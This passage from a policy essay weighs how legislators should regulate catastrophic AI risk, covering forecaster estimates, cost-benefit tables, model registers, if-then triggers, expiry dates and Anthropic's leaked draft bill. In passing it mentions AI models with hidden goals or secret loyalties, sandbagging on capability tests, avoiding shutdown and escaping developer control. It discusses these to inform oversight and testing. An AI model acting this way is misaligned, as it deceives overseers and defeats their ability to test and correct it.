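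Published estimates fall on both sides of this line. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 3% among AI experts. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together forecasters sceptical about AI risk and others concerned about it. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 0.12% and the concerned group's was about 20%. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either estimate.

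These people were estimating something much worse than a loss of $200 billion, and over a longer period than most budgets cover. Their numbers are still useful for showing how sensitive the decision is:

| Chance of disaster | Who gave a figure like this | Net benefit if the law always works | Net benefit if it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.12%** | Sceptical forecasters | –$0.76 billion | –$0.98 billion |
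| **0.38%** | Superforecasters | –$0.24 billion | –$0.92 billion |
| **3%** | AI experts in the tournament | +$5 billion | –$0.4 billion |
| **5%** | AI researchers in the survey | +$9 billion | $0 |
| **20%** | Concerned forecasters | +$39 billion | +$3 billion |

The last column matters because nobody knows how well such a law would work. If it prevented only one disaster in ten, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 5% to justify the cost, and the tournament's AI experts would join the superforecasters in rejecting it. Assuming greater damage lowers the required chance. If a disaster did $20 trillion of damage, a fully effective law would pay for itself at any chance above 0.005%, and even the sceptics would support it. Anyone can therefore justify the law by assuming a large enough disaster, so legislators have good reason to be suspicious of arguments that depend on one.

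Such calculations also leave out harms that are hard to quantify, which Kaminski considers a general weakness of risk regulation. Another weakness is that risk regulation can present political choices as technical ones. The $200 billion figure, for example, would depend on someone's judgment of how much it was worth to prevent a secretly loyal model from influencing an election. Kaminski also notes that risk regulation usually does not compensate injured people, and that the kind used for AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. A legislator who adopted the $1 billion law would still need liability rules for the harm that law failed to prevent.

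### What waiting is worth

Waiting is sensible if legislators learn something that could change their minds, and if not too much goes wrong in the meantime. Suppose a legislator thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are equally likely to be right. The law always works, and its cost and the danger are both spread evenly over ten years. Adopting it today has an expected value, in billions of dollars, of:

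½ × (0.38% × 200 – 1) + ½ × (3% × 200 – 1) = ½ × (–0.24) + ½ × 5 = 2.38

If the legislator could learn the right figure immediately, they would adopt the law only if it was 3%, for an expected value of ½ × $5 billion, or $2.5 billion. The information is therefore worth at most $120 million. If it takes a year to arrive, a tenth of the law's benefit is lost and waiting is worth only ½ × 0.9 × $5 billion, or $2.25 billion, so the legislator should act now.

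A more expensive law changes the answer. If the law cost $5 billion, the legislator would do better to wait:

| Policy | Law costing $1 billion | Law costing $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt now and keep for ten years** | +$2.38 billion | –$1.62 billion |
| **Wait a year for the right figure, then decide** | +$2.25 billion | +$0.45 billion |
| **Adopt now and repeal after a year if the figure is 0.38%** | +$2.49 billion | +$0.29 billion |

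For less burdensome laws, the best policy is to act now and be willing to change course. This favours starting with testing and monitoring, and demanding better evidence before banning whole classes of models.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that the right figure will be known after a year. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their two groups closer to agreement, but found few that would help much. One of the more useful was whether evaluators would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Governments can test for this, but they need access to the models. A government that waits without requiring any testing may have learned little after a year.

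In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Herbosch treats this moratorium as the hands-off extreme of American policy. States could not have enforced new rules even if harm had become obvious in the second year, though supporters could call the moratorium a way of waiting until the technology was better understood. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

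### Duties that produce evidence

A government that wants better evidence can require companies to supply it. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws of this kind, including incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and registration of models. Herbosch, who worries about the burden of regulation, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends a few narrow duties, such as thorough documentation and clear accountability, that would provide most of the safety with little loss of innovation.

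*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) develops a proposal for a register of AI models that Hadfield first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Governments already register cars, pesticides and medical devices, but the United States has no register specifically for AI models. Developers of the most advanced models would have to tell the government, in confidence, the size of each model, the sources of its training data, the tests they had run and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test. The threshold for registration would be just above the size of the largest model then available, because the government lacks knowledge about models beyond that size, whether or not danger begins there.

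Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work. This would give foreign developers a reason to register too. The government could also stop businesses from legally using a model by suspending its registration. In Hadfield's example, one developer reports a dangerous ability that other developers have not yet tested for, and the government could suspend the other models while their developers checked.

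Hadfield's register suits current knowledge because developers can comply without agreeing on what misalignment is. But even with penalties for fraud and incomplete answers, the register would contain only what developers knew and were willing to reveal. It would not expose the office-scheduling agent's hidden goal unless somebody had already noticed it. The off-switch is much stronger than the rest of the proposal. Legislators would have to decide what evidence justified a suspension, which raises the argument about proof again. Hadfield leaves open whether the checks should apply when a business runs a model only internally.

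Governments could also test their own rules. Kolt suggests paying members of the public to find weaknesses in risky AI systems, and offering randomly chosen groups different rewards to see which works best. Officials could then plant weaknesses and count how many the participants found. A regulator could similarly plant a harmless secret loyalty in a test model and check whether licensed auditors noticed it.

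### Triggers and expiry dates

Legislators can pass a conditional rule now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require a developer to keep a model off the open internet if testers found that it could break into a well-defended network without help. Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), recommends that companies and governments make plans like this. Sceptics should find such a rule easier to accept, because they expect it never to apply. If they are wrong, legislators do not have to start a long negotiation during an emergency.

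A model's abilities should usually trigger legal duties, because testers can check abilities more easily than inclinations. A model might still perform below its ability in tests, and a developer might stop testing just before the model reached the threshold. The law would therefore have to specify who does the tests and how often, and treat a missing result as if the model had reached the threshold, so that developers could not reduce their duties by testing less carefully.

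An expiry date deals with the opposite mistake, passing a law that turns out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example, repealing the cheaper law after a year was worth more than keeping it regardless, but legislatures rarely repeal laws. If the law expires automatically after, say, four years, its supporters have to make their case again with whatever evidence has appeared.

An expiry date works only if the law produces evidence in the meantime. If no model has escaped after four years, supporters will credit the law and opponents will conclude that there was never any danger. A register or regular testing would help, because officials could see whether models had become more deceptive and whether safeguards had stopped any attempts to escape. Expiry dates also have political risks, because AI companies would know when to lobby against renewal. Congress let the American ban on assault weapons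 expire in 2004, after ten years, and nobody had to prove that it had failed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would set a demanding standard of proof. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

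The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

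The word "imminent" excludes most of the risks in the earlier calculation. A 3% chance of a $200 billion disaster over ten years has an expected cost of $6 billion, but few judges would call it imminent. The draft would probably not have let the government block the models behind the Hugging Face breach, since the damage was far below $1 billion and the attack had ended before OpenAI knew about it. A court might have accepted that the next breach could be far worse, but the department would have had to prove it.

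Critics also objected that the draft would do little to collect evidence. Evaluators would examine developers' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves. Developers could also pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, includes standards and licensing for evaluators. Hashim nevertheless thinks Anthropic's draft is better on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

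The draft would also have made it harder to correct mistakes. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the evidence of danger had grown, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

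Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended parts of the company's draft bill and promised changes to others in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted to guard it against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

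Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplaces because some mistakes with advanced AI may be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing its case, with a quick way to challenge the decision in court. He wrote that the government had already done roughly this with Anthropic's Fable 5, but without a formal procedure, and that its action had damaged relations with allies.

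The Fable 5 case supports both men. It suggests that officials will sometimes act before they can prove much, and that a company has good reason to fear how officials will use that power. A short suspension followed by a prompt court hearing would address much of what concerns each man. The suspension would still be expensive for a developer whose model turned out to be harmless, so the law might have to provide compensation.

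Anthropic has since asked for more. On 30 November its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But his proposed speed limit on self-improvement would restrict developers without waiting for documented harm.

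Congress may be more receptive to such rules in 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may not welcome one.
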